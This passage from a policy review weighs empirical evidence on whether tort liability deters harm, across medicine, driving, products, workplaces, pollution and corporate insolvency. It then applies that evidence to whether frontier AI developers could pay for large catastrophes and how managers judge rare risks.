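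The review lists several exceptions. Besides Zabinski and Black's findings on non-fatal injuries and Currie and MacLeod's on birth complications, it includes a 2012 study by Cotet, which found that caps increased deaths from medical and surgical complications. By contrast, two studies found fewer accidental deaths, excluding traffic accidents. Evidence of defensive medicine is also weaker than the overall conclusion suggests. Caps had no clear effect on diagnostic tests, the best-known example of defensive medicine. Across all types of reform, the reviewers counted ten reductions, ten increases and thirty null results for intensive procedures in childbirth.

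Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn about the methods used in much of this research. When states adopt a reform in different years, the standard calculation can use early adopters as a comparison group for later ones. If the reform's effect grows over time, as Zabinski and Black found, the estimate can be very wrong. Newer methods correct for this, but few of the studies used them.

### No-fault car insurance

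Normally, a careless driver is liable for injuries to other people, and the driver's insurer usually pays. Under a no-fault system, each injured person claims from their own insurer, no matter who caused the accident, and loses some or all of the right to sue. If liability makes drivers more careful, no-fault should lead to more accidents.

Van Rooij and Brownlee summarise two reviews of this research, which together cover eleven studies. Six studies found that no-fault increased fatal accidents, by 2% to 15%, and five found no effect, so any effect is probably an increase, as the theory predicts.

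Differences between the laws explain some of the disagreement. New Zealand and Quebec adopted pure no-fault systems, and some researchers found that traffic deaths rose markedly after the change. American no-fault laws are narrower. They mainly rule out lawsuits over relatively minor accidents, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. A driver who kills someone can still be sued, so these laws should have a smaller effect on deaths.

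Some American studies, however, found a substantial effect. Cohen and Dehejia, in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, estimated that limits on drivers' liability raised deaths by about 10%. They also found that deaths increased when more drivers had insurance, an example of moral hazard, in which people take less care when someone else bears the loss. *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, suggests how this might happen. Drivers may go a little faster, neglect their seat belts or drink before driving. They may also drive more, which is a change in activity rather than care.

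States often adopted no-fault to bring down insurance costs. If those states already had unusual traffic or accident trends, the trends would look like effects of the law in a simple comparison with other states. In *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) tried to correct for this with data from all US states between 1982 and 1994, and still found more fatal accidents under no-fault. But Heaton and Helland (2008), who examined the broadest range of accident types, found no effect on accident rates. Their result is a problem for the deterrence explanation because American no-fault laws mostly remove liability for minor accidents, so minor accidents should have increased the most.

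Liability may have only a modest effect on drivers, because the risk of being hurt or killed in a crash gives them a strong reason to drive carefully under any liability rule. Managers who release a dangerous product usually face much less physical danger than their customers do.

### Two experiments

Experiments avoid the difficulty of comparing states, but the stakes are smaller and the participants are usually students. Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, surveyed about 700 first-year law students on how likely they would be to engage in various risky behaviours. The legal consequences differed between versions of the survey. The threat of criminal punishment made students much less willing to take the risks, but the threat of paying damages had no significant effect. The situations were imaginary, and students may not think about damages the way a company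 with lawyers and accountants does.

Eisenberg and Engel (2014) had students play a public goods game for money. Each player can contribute to a common fund that benefits the whole group, or hold back and profit from what the others put in. Cooperation in such games tends to decline as players notice others holding back. In this version, players who had been harmed could sometimes claim damages, and the experimenters varied the chance of a claim and the amount.

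Van Rooij and Brownlee report a laboratory game in which cooperation declined seriously over time even when damages equaled the harm. Liability helped only when a claim was likely enough or when damages were three times the normal amount, which is roughly what the theory of damages multipliers predicts. Playing a laboratory game is very different from setting a company's safety budget, but the result shows that ordinary damages can fail even when the rules are simple and the players know them.

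### Why a finding of no effect is weak evidence

Many of the studies above found no statistically significant effect, which could mean that liability has no effect or that the data were too noisy to show one. The data can be noisy because malpractice is rare and hospital records do not clearly separate it from bad luck. Needleman argues that reviewers who count only significant results undervalue the evidence as a whole. He says that in all but one of the liability-reform studies that Mello and colleagues reviewed, the estimates were consistent with care getting worse after liability was cut. That claim seems too strong, because Mello and colleagues describe several studies with significant results in the opposite direction, including one in which deaths fell after states capped non-economic damages.

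A better reason for caution is that malpractice law gives doctors only a weak financial incentive. Only 2% to 3% of patients injured by negligence file a claim, and about half of those who file receive any money. Doctors or their insurers therefore pay for little more than 1% of negligent injuries. In the earlier numerical example, a company that counted less than 5% of the harm spent nothing on safety. A cap on damages that reduces doctors' already tiny share of the harm might likewise have no effect, even if bearing a much larger share would make people careful.

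Research on crime suggests the same. Van Rooij and Brownlee cite studies in which punishment began to deter only once its likelihood passed a threshold between 25% and 40%, depending on the crime. If malpractice has a similar threshold, the likelihood of a penalty is well below it in every American state, with or without a cap on damages.

Insurance weakens the incentive further. Most doctors carry malpractice insurance, and their premiums depend on their specialty and where they work, not their claims record, so a careless surgeon pays about the same as a careful one. Claims seldom exceed the insured amount, and doctors can pass some of the cost of premiums on to patients. Currie and MacLeod conclude that doctors fear lawsuits mainly for the time, stress and damage to their reputation. A national database that hospitals can search records any payment to settle a claim.

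A cap on damages leaves most of these costs in place. It might still reduce the number of lawsuits, because a smaller award makes a case less attractive to a victim's lawyer, but Frakes and Jena point out that researchers have not consistently found this effect. If a cap left doctors about as likely to be sued as before, they had little reason to change how they worked. They may also have misjudged how likely a lawsuit was.

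Because of these features, evidence from medicine could understate or overstate how companies respond to liability. A large company that pays its own damages, or whose insurer charges it more for a bad record, has a stronger financial reason than a doctor to prevent accidents. But it may lack a doctor's personal contact with the people it could hurt.

Most of the studies also test a reduction in liability from a level people were already used to. Mello and colleagues note that comparing places with more and less liability cannot show what care would be like with none. The military hospitals come closer to showing this, but their doctors trained in a profession that lawsuits had already helped shape. Removing liability may not undo the procedures and habits it helped create. Frakes and Jena's results suggest this, since doctors improved when the law required more of them but did not get worse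 when it required less. If this is common, studies of damage caps would find little change even where liability had originally made care safer.

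## Evidence from companies: products, workplaces and pollution

There are good reasons to expect a large company to respond to liability more than a doctor or a driver does. Its lawyers and accountants can estimate what accidents will cost, it may have enough accidents each year to see which precautions work, and its managers answer to shareholders who lose money when it pays damages. But a company has ways of avoiding liability that a doctor lacks. It can go bankrupt, put its dangerous work into a subsidiary, or take risks that won't cost it anything until its current managers have retired.

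An early review suggests that these escape routes matter. Dewees and Trebilcock (1992), in *The Efficacy of the Tort System and Its Alternatives*, compared five kinds of accident and concluded that lawsuits deterred car accidents best and pollution worst. The evidence on products and medicine was mixed. Their ranking is more than thirty years old, but it is a reason not to assume that companies always respond more to liability than individuals do. Later studies help explain when they do.

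### Products

Manufacturers have some reason to make safe products even if nobody can sue them, because customers will pay less for a product they know is dangerous. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, argues that liability can therefore improve safety only where the market fails, for example when customers do not know about a risk.

Lawsuits clearly cost manufacturers money. In a study of 29 product liability suits, Viscusi and Joni Hersch found that awards against companies lowered their share prices relative to those of similar firms. Prices fell even when newspapers reported that a suit was pending. It is harder to show that these costs lead to safer products. Viscusi cites two studies of liability and innovation at individual firms, and neither supported the textbook view that higher liability costs bring safer products to market.

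Viscusi and Michael Moore found that higher liability costs went with more spending on product research and development when liability was low, but with less when it was very high, perhaps because the cheapest way to avoid lawsuits was to withdraw a product or never launch it. Research spending is only a rough measure of safety, since a new product may be no safer than the old one, and Viscusi concedes that cause and effect are hard to separate. He also found that industries with rapid technological change had high liability costs relative to sales. He took this as a sign that courts dislike new technologies, though it could also mean that new technologies hurt more people.

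Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, measured safety more directly by comparing non-road accidental deaths across American states from 1981 to 2000, as states adopted eight kinds of law that limited liability. Four of the reforms were associated with fewer deaths and two with more. Overall, the study linked the reforms to about 24,000 fewer deaths.

Rubin and Shepherd suggested several explanations but could not tell which applied. Lower liability costs may make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them. Doctors may move to states where they face fewer lawsuits, and people may be more careful when they expect less compensation.

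The headline number also makes the result look more solid than it is. The table shows their main estimates alongside ones that allow for deaths already rising or falling at a different rate in each state. The percentages are calculated from their coefficients.

| Reform | Change in deaths, main estimate | Change after allowing for state trends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | −3.5% | −2.2% (weak evidence) |
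| Higher standard of proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% (not significant) |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% (not significant) |
| Limits on interest for the time before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Deducting the victim's own insurance payments from the award | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Letting the jury hear about those insurance payments | +2.4% (weak evidence) | −1.2% (not significant) |

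The other two reforms, a cap on punitive damages and a limit on collecting all the damages from one of several defendants, had no significant effect in either version.

After the adjustment, product liability reform has no detectable effect, and the only estimate that is statistically significant by the usual standard is an increase in deaths. That estimate is for a reform that can let an injurer pay nothing if the victim was insured, so it fits the theory of deterrence, but one significant estimate out of eight is weak evidence. Viscusi cites the figure of 24,000 and concludes that "reductions in liability costs enhance safety", which is too firm a conclusion to draw from these numbers.

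Comparing states is a poor way to learn how manufacturers respond to liability. A company that sells the same ladder in every state has little reason to redesign it when one state changes its law. Many of the deaths in the study were from falls, poisonings and drownings, and in many of those cases there was probably no company to sue.

Research on a federal law avoids the first of these problems. In 1994 Congress ended most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared aircraft on either side of that age limit and found that accidents became about 14% less likely when the manufacturer was no longer liable. Owners retired old aircraft, made fewer night flights and took more precautions, such as filing flight plans, apparently because they had lost the right to sue. The study is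 weaker evidence about manufacturers, because they had designed and sold the affected aircraft long before they could have known about the law.

Aircraft owners could prevent many of these accidents themselves, so shifting the cost to them improved safety. This resembles Currie and MacLeod's explanation that doctors took more care when their liability depended more on their own conduct. Users of a chatbot can prevent some of the harm it might do to them, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model cannot influence how the model behaves.

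### Workplaces and boardrooms

Workplace injuries provide clearer evidence. Most American employers must carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays injured employees on a fixed schedule regardless of fault. In return, employees generally give up the right to sue their employer. The system works much like strict liability with modest damages. A large employer's premium rises with its own past claims, so an accident costs it money within a few years. A small employer's premium is closer to the average for its industry.

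Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, compared workplace death rates across states and industries with different levels of benefits. They estimated that deaths would be at least a fifth more common without workers' compensation. Deaths are a good measure because generous benefits also encourage workers to report minor injuries, which can hide a fall in accidents. The study's main weakness is that states with generous benefits may have had safer workplaces for other reasons, such as stronger unions.

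Dewees and Trebilcock also concluded that these insurance charges deter workplace accidents more than lawsuits did, or would if employees could sue again. Workers' compensation pays for a much larger share of injuries than malpractice insurance does, because the worker does not have to prove fault. A large employer with a bad record also pays a higher premium, unlike a surgeon with a bad record.

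Van Rooij and Brownlee found conclusive evidence of deterrence in only one field, shareholder lawsuits against company directors. Most large companies buy insurance that covers their directors and executives in these lawsuits. If the threat of being sued restrains executives, those with more insurance should take more risk.

*Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance and Acquisition Outcomes* (Lin, Officer and Zou, 2011) studied takeovers by Canadian companies, which have to disclose this insurance. Companies whose executives had more cover saw their shares do worse when they announced a takeover, and they tended to pay more for what they bought. These results may overstate the effect of insurance, because executives who plan risky deals have a reason to buy more of it. Shareholders are also unusually well placed to sue, because they can see the loss in the share price within a day and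 specialised law firms look for such cases. People injured by a company's product or pollution may take years to discover the cause.

### Companies that cannot pay

The best test of whether judgment-proof firms take too little care comes from the Texas oil and gas fields. When a well stops producing, its operator has to plug it to keep it from leaking methane or contaminating groundwater. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. In the late 1990s, two fifths of Texas operators had annual revenue below about $86,000 in 2010 dollars, so plugging a single well could cost more than they earned in a year. An operator could pump until a well ran dry, go out of business and leave the "orphan" well to the state.

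In 2001 Texas passed a law that required operators to post a bond or buy similar cover, so that someone else would pay if they could not. Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, which meant that operators could not put off the date. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this change to study what happens when bankruptcy no longer offers an easy way out. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports these changes:

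| Outcome | All operators | Smallest 80% of operators |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among firms leaving the industry | −65% | −76% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | −25% | −33% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig | −69% | Not measured separately |

Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month after it. Violations by large operators, which could already pay for the damage they did, did not change meaningfully.

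Some of the improvement came from firms leaving the industry. About 16% of all operators went out of business in the year the rule took effect, 5 or 6 percentage points more than usual. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left, up from 17% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. The smaller firms' output fell by about 5%, and many of their wells changed hands. Boomhower reports that most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, though some of the most expensive production stopped altogether. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the firms that left were the small drillers with the worst records.

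The bond affected activity as well as care. Some wells had been worth running only because their operators expected other people to pay for the damage. When operators could no longer leave that cost to others, they sold or shut those wells.

The study's main difficulty is that the rule applied to every operator within a year, so the environmental results depend largely on comparing Texas before and after the rule. As a check, Boomhower compared Texas with Louisiana, where the rule did not apply. This reduced the estimated fall in blowouts from 69% to 51% and gave a similar result for orphan wells. Boomhower could not reliably match blowout records to individual operators, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from small firms. The study also tests the effect of making operators able to pay while the threat of private lawsuits stayed much the same.

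Bonds have not solved the problem of unplugged wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells often pass to low-revenue firms. After the transfer, the wells produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be plugged. The United States still has an estimated 2.1 million abandoned, unplugged wells. Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells* (2025) reports that Texas taxpayers still pay when an operator goes out of business before plugging its wells.

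A rich company can get some of the same protection by doing dangerous work through a subsidiary. The law normally treats the subsidiary as a separate company, so the parent can lose only what it has invested. A 1998 Supreme Court decision strengthened this protection in part of the country, so researchers could measure its effect.

The case, *United States v. Bestfoods*, concerned the Superfund law of 1980, which makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up. They are liable to the government rather than to injured people, but this liability also comes after the harm. Courts in some regions had made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself.

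Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in those regions with plants in regions where courts had already protected parents, using data on almost 7,000 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% in the affected regions relative to the others. Plants cut back by 15% to 17% on changes to their production processes that would have reduced pollution, while output and employment did not measurably change. In this case, companies took less care without doing more of the activity.

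The increase may have been only 5% to 9% because the ruling mattered only for subsidiaries that might become insolvent. Akey and Appel found that the increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts, and an unrelated regional trend would be hard pressed to explain that pattern. The increase was also larger where executives' pay rewarded them for volatility in the company's share price. Such executives gain a lot if a gamble succeeds and lose less if it fails, so the company's liability may be a poor guide to their own incentives.

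The study relies on releases that companies report themselves. Akey and Appel point out that companies are penalized for false reports, not high releases, and that an official audit's estimates were within 3% of the companies' own in most industries. A harder problem is that regulators may have pursued weak subsidiaries less after the ruling because there was less money to recover. If so, some of the extra pollution may be due to weaker enforcement and not only to the parents' protection.

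Companies with more complicated structures also seem to pollute more. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that an additional layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and a company with dirty operations has a stronger reason to add layers.

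### A bill that arrives decades later

For six decades, until 2013, DuPont released a toxic chemical called PFOA, or C8, while making Teflon. At least at the start, it could easily have paid for its pollution. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits to reconstruct what DuPont's executives knew and what they stood to gain.

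The study focuses on a meeting in 1984. By then the company knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. It had just learned that the chemical was in the water supplies of nearby communities. The executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it but pay for equipment to reduce the pollution, or continue as before. They chose to continue as before, and the company later doubled production.

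The documents do not suggest that the executives overlooked the legal danger. People inside DuPont called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". But DuPont did not pay significant sums until 2017, 33 years after the meeting. Shapira and Zingales calculate that $1 billion paid in 2017 was equivalent to only $100 million in 1984, which implies a discount rate of about 7% a year. Even if the executives had foreseen the full billion, polluting without the equipment would have been more profitable as long as they put the chance of being caught and punished below 19%.

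These figures imply a counted share of about 2% for an executive who expects a 19% chance of paying and discounts the payment to a tenth. The share can be this low even if the executive judges the chemical's harm accurately. A court could cancel the effect of the delay by adding full interest from the date of the harm, and Shapira and Zingales propose changing the rules on such interest.

The study cannot show what probability the executives had in mind. It argues that the probability was probably below 19%, because it took a series of unlikely events to hold the company to account. This seems plausible, but it is an inference about what people thought four decades ago. The study also covers only one company, chosen because its wealth and good reputation made it an unlikely offender. It shows that delay can defeat liability even at such a company, but not how often this happens.

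Ramakrishnan cites research in which fear of bad publicity from lawsuits deterred companies more than the money at stake. DuPont's executives had little reason to fear such publicity. By the time the story reached the news, the people responsible in the 1980s had died or retired, or the coverage didn't mention them.

Some harms from AI would be discovered much faster. If a model helped someone shut down a power grid, the damage would be obvious the same day, although it might take years to settle who was liable. Gradual harm, such as the effect of long-term chatbot use on mental health, would give a company more time to collect the profits before it had to pay. A bigger penalty might not help when harm is gradual, and Shapira and Zingales warn that it could give a company even more reason to suppress what it knows.

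### Can frontier AI developers pay?

Whether an AI developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident as well as the size of the company. Trout considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. When he did his analysis in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions. Trout concludes that none of them would be judgment-proof against a liability of that size.

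Start-ups are in a weaker position. Most of their assets are algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which creditors would find hard to sell. Their employees could leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce agreements that forbid it. Trout thinks having to pay $20 billion could bankrupt companies such as Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money, depending on how investors reacted to the disaster. xAI seemed safer because it had valuable computer chips and a wealthy backer in Elon Musk.

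The result surprised Trout, who had expected the industry's main problem to be inability to pay. He now puts more weight on other pressures, including competition. His conclusion on this point runs against the interest of his employer, which insures AI risks, because inability to pay is one of the standard arguments for compulsory insurance.

Ramakrishnan considers much larger disasters and writes that paying for all the harm in some of them would bankrupt "even the most deep-pocketed developers". The two views are compatible, as the following table shows. It gives the largest share of each loss that a developer could have at stake. The first two rows use investors' valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI by March 2025, and the third represents a very large technology company. The losses are Trout's $20 billion and three figures from Ramakrishnan's examples.

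| Value of the developer | $20 billion loss | $200 billion loss | $1 trillion loss | $5 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 100% | 30% | 6% | 1% |
| $300 billion | 100% | 100% | 30% | 6% |
| $2 trillion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The valuations in the table go out of date quickly. By September 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, about three times the figure shown. But even if a $60 billion company grew tenfold, its entire value would cover only 12% of the damage from a $5 trillion catastrophe. BP survived its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which cost it about $65 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. No developer in the table could pay more than a fraction of the damage if its model helped someone start a comparable pandemic.

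Market value is a better guide to a developer's incentives than to what victims would receive. It includes the future profits that investors expect. The owners would lose those profits in a bankruptcy, so they have a reason to protect them. Victims could collect only what was left after the disaster, when the expected profits might be gone.

The table also assumes that the whole company is liable. Akey and Appel's results are a reason for caution about this, because a wealthy parent company may not have to pay for harm its subsidiary causes. Investors in a start-up have similar protection, however rich they are.

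Ramakrishnan's case for negligence if a developer cannot pay in full also applies when care changes the size of the catastrophe rather than its probability. He imagines a developer that can release a model in two ways, the riskier of which is more profitable. Both carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, but the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage after the safer release and $5 trillion after the riskier one. If the developer has $800 billion, under strict liability it has a 1% chance of losing everything either way, an expected loss of $8 billion, so it will choose the riskier release even if the extra profit is tiny.

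Under negligence, a developer would give up as much as $8 billion in profit to choose the safer release if it were sure a court would approve of that release and condemn the riskier one. It would give up only up to $2 billion if choosing the safer release improved its chance of escaping liability by 25 percentage points. The safer release reduces society's expected loss by $40 billion, so even a developer that was sure how the court would rule would give up at most a fifth of that amount.

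Ramakrishnan also expects lawyers and compliance staff to have less influence over a company's decisions about testing under strict liability than under negligence. Under negligence, the chief lawyer can tell the company's leaders that better testing offers some protection against bankruptcy, an argument that is not available under strict liability. This sounds reasonable, but none of the studies above tests it.

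### When companies respond clearly

Companies responded most clearly where they found it hard to avoid paying. Workers' compensation covers most workplace injuries without a dispute over fault, and large employers soon bear the cost through their premiums. The Texas bond stopped small operators from using bankruptcy to avoid paying but changed little for large ones, and it was the small operators whose violations fell. *Bestfoods* made it easier for parent companies to avoid paying, and pollution rose most where they were most likely to use that protection. In all three cases, the company that paid could also have prevented the harm.

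The size of the change in liability also matters. The Texas law took some operators from bearing very little of the cost of an abandoned well to bearing much of it. A malpractice cap slightly reduces an already small share of the cost, and one state's product liability reform affects a small part of a national manufacturer's sales. Unsurprisingly, studies of those reforms mostly found weak or conflicting effects.

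A large AI developer that causes a moderately expensive accident would meet some of these conditions, because it could pay and could have taken more care. It is much less certain whether the victims could prove their case and how soon they would be paid. In the largest catastrophes, even a large developer could not pay the full damages.

Injuries at work and abandoned wells are also common enough for insurers to price, so a company that misjudges the risk soon finds out from its premiums. A developer considering a catastrophe that has never happened has no record of past losses to correct its estimate, however much money it has. Its response to liability will depend much more on what its managers believe.

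## How managers judge lawsuits and rare disasters

Few researchers have asked company managers how likely they think a lawsuit is or what they expect it to cost. More studies cover managers' beliefs about regulatory fines, which resemble damages because a company pays them after doing something wrong. Others compare doctors' beliefs about malpractice suits with how often patients sue.

### What companies know about penalties

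In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan tested whether news of a severe penalty reaches other companies in the same industry. They picked eight penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in the second half of 2000. One was for a Denver metal plater that let toxic metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. The researchers then telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and states.

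Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry. While 89% could remember a fine against some other company, they had heard of few of the fines that regulators imposed. The median respondent recalled eight fines nationwide over the previous year or two, but Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in one year.

The researchers also described the case as a hypothetical and asked what would happen to the offender. The median respondent put the chance of detection at 70%, and nearly everyone thought a fine would probably follow. But 68% of those who guessed the size of the fine were too low by a factor of ten, and only 4% were too high by as much. Even among people who had heard of the case, 59% guessed far too low.

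A company that judged the chance of a fine correctly but expected a tenth of the amount would have a counted share of 0.1. This figure may overstate the error, because the agency's press releases probably feature unusually large penalties. The guesses might have been closer for an ordinary case.

These beliefs had little connection with what companies did. Some 63% of the managers said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act, usually by reviewing their environmental programmes and sometimes by buying equipment. Those who thought detection and a fine more likely, or who expected a larger fine, were no more likely to have acted, but those who could describe specific penalties were. Thornton and colleagues suggest that a memorable case works mainly as a reminder to check existing routines, and that it also reassures law-abiding companies that their competitors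 are not getting away with breaking the law.

That explanation is plausible, but the managers were describing their own past behaviour, and those who took action after a case may remember it better because they acted. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers of chemical and electroplating plants and reached a compatible conclusion. Years of inspections and enforcement mattered far more to these managers than any particular penalty, and the threat of punishment worried managers at small and medium-sized firms much more than those at large ones.

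### A direct test in nursing homes

In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai came closer to testing the economic theory itself. They interviewed the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes between 1988 and 1990, soon after the government introduced 31 standards of care. The homes had about 40 employees on average, and most of their heads had the final say on important decisions. If expected punishment works through the beliefs of the person in charge, its effect should be easier to find in these homes than in most organisations.

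The head of each home estimated the chance that the government would discover a persistent failure to meet six standards, the chance of each possible sanction and how much it would hurt. Braithwaite and Makkai multiplied these together, as the theory requires, and found no significant relationship between the result and the home's score from government inspectors. In some of their calculations, homes complied slightly better when their heads thought state inspectors were more likely to detect a failure, but not in the fullest one. The severity of the sanctions had no deterrent effect.

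The theory did no better when tested only on for-profit homes, on heads who owned the business, or on heads who said they had thought about the legal consequences. It also failed when tested only on standards that were cheap to meet.

The heads put the chance of detection by the federal government at 76% on average and the chance of most sanctions after detection at just under 60%. Braithwaite and Makkai, who knew the homes well from their fieldwork, thought these figures unrealistically high. The study is therefore better evidence about managers who already expect punishment than about those who dismiss it. Some heads also admitted they were guessing, and random guesses would hide a real effect. Still, if managers weigh how likely and how severe punishment would be, as the theory assumes, some pattern should have been visible among 410 of them.

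### The chance of punishment and its size

In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In the model of liability, however, doubling the chance of having to pay has the same effect as doubling the payment. If companies behave like the people in the crime research, making it easier for victims to prove their cases would improve safety more than multiplying the damages.

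Companies may differ from criminals in how they weigh the chance of a penalty against its size. Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, gave environmental managers at American chemical plants a series of hypothetical situations, each with a stated chance and size of fine. The managers responded equally to increases in either. In similar experiments, prisoners responded more to the chance of detection, while students usually responded more to the size of the penalty.

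The researchers told the managers in this experiment the odds. Outside the experiment, managers have to make their own estimates, and if they underestimate large fines by a factor of ten, they may not notice when a court or legislature doubles them. They may more easily notice a change in the chance of being caught, since they see how often inspectors visit. The experiment shows that managers can weigh a known risk sensibly, which is useful mainly where someone can tell them what the risk is.

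Managers in the study also said they would make more effort to comply after a fine, even when the scenario specified that the chance and size of the next fine were unchanged. A fully informed and rational company would have no reason to do this. Earnhart and Friesen suggest that people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and their own punishment is especially easy to recall. Few companies have had this experience. None of the plants in the sample had received a penalty in the previous two years.

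### Doctors who expect too many lawsuits

People can also overestimate their legal risk. Doctors in New York thought they had a 20% chance of being sued in a given year, when the real figure was about 6%, according to LSU Law's *Myth 1*. The gap was wider in parts of the state where malpractice had been widely publicized.

Radiologists who read mammograms made a similar mistake. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists overestimate mammography malpractice risk* reports two surveys:

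| Year of survey | Expected chance of a mammography suit in the next five years | Share who had faced one in the previous five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 41% | 8% |
| 2006 | 35% | 10% |

Radiologists who had been sued, or who knew a colleague who had, expected more lawsuits than other radiologists did. The second column may understate the risk a little if some radiologists stopped reading mammograms after a claim, but that could hardly explain a fourfold difference.

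Doctors' beliefs about their legal risk help to explain why caps on damages often had little effect on them. *Physicians' Fears of Malpractice Lawsuits are Not Assuaged by Tort Reforms*, based on a national survey, found that doctors worried a great deal about being sued even in states where insurance premiums and other indicators suggested a low risk. Doctors in states with common tort reforms were only modestly less worried. A legislature can cut doctors' liability without changing what they believe about it. Comparisons between states will then show little effect, even if those beliefs strongly influence how doctors work.

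Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues (2013), in *High Physician Concern About Malpractice Risk Predicts More Aggressive Diagnostic Testing*, matched doctors' answers to a 2008 survey with the bills for their elderly patients who came in with chest pain, headache or lower back pain. Doctors who were very worried about malpractice were the most likely to practise defensive medicine, but the researchers found no consistent relationship between defensive medicine and the actual legal risk in the doctor's state.

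Worry about lawsuits may not have caused the defensive medicine, though. Radiologists who expected more lawsuits were also more anxious about uncertainty in general, and an anxious doctor might order more tests even if nobody could sue. AuntMinnie's *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls* describes a survey in which radiologists said fear of lawsuits influenced their practice, but their level of concern had no direct association with how often they called patients back for further examination.

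LSU Law notes that many doctors regard lawsuits as random, which may partly explain why their fear of being sued does not make them more careful. A doctor who thinks a lawsuit is likely, and that good work does nothing to prevent it, has no financial reason to take more care. Ordering another scan, however, creates a record that might help in court.

People who know the law less well can also fear it more. Van Rooij and Brownlee cite a comparison in which doctors in Texas knew the law less well than doctors in Denmark, but feared liability much more and practised far more defensively.

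### Disasters that have not happened yet

Doctors hear about malpractice suits from colleagues and the news, but managers get no such reminders of a disaster that has never happened in their industry. People also treat very small probabilities inconsistently.

In a 1993 experiment reported in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey had participants bid for insurance against losing real money. When the chance of a loss was 1%, the bids split between people who bid nothing and people who bid several times the expected loss. The average bid would describe almost nobody. A study of how companies respond on average to the threat of a catastrophe could likewise miss the companies that ignore it.

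How people learn about a risk partly determines which error they make. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev gave two groups the same choices. One group read the odds, while the other had to discover them by pressing buttons on a computer as often as they liked and seeing what came up. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned from experience.

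Most participants stopped after about fifteen presses in total. Someone who tries the risky option seven times has about an even chance of never seeing the large loss, so it is natural to conclude that the option is safe. A company's experience can be even more misleading. If it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, it has a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Its managers can then honestly point to a decade without a disaster, but a company with a tenth of the risk would probably have the same record.

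A large company has engineers and consultants who can describe a danger before it occurs, so it does not have to rely on experience alone. For their 2018 book *Mastering Catastrophic Risk*, Howard Kunreuther and Michael Useem interviewed leaders of firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A danger could seem so improbable that managers did not consider it at all, and many firms had paid little attention to unlikely disasters until one struck them or a company they knew. Directors and executives then became much more involved in managing such risks.

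Kunreuther has long recommended restating a small annual risk as the risk over a longer period. A 1% annual chance of a flood becomes a 22% chance of at least one flood in 25 years, which is harder to dismiss. Restating the risk this way helps only if someone has a credible estimate of the annual risk, which is often missing for a new technology.

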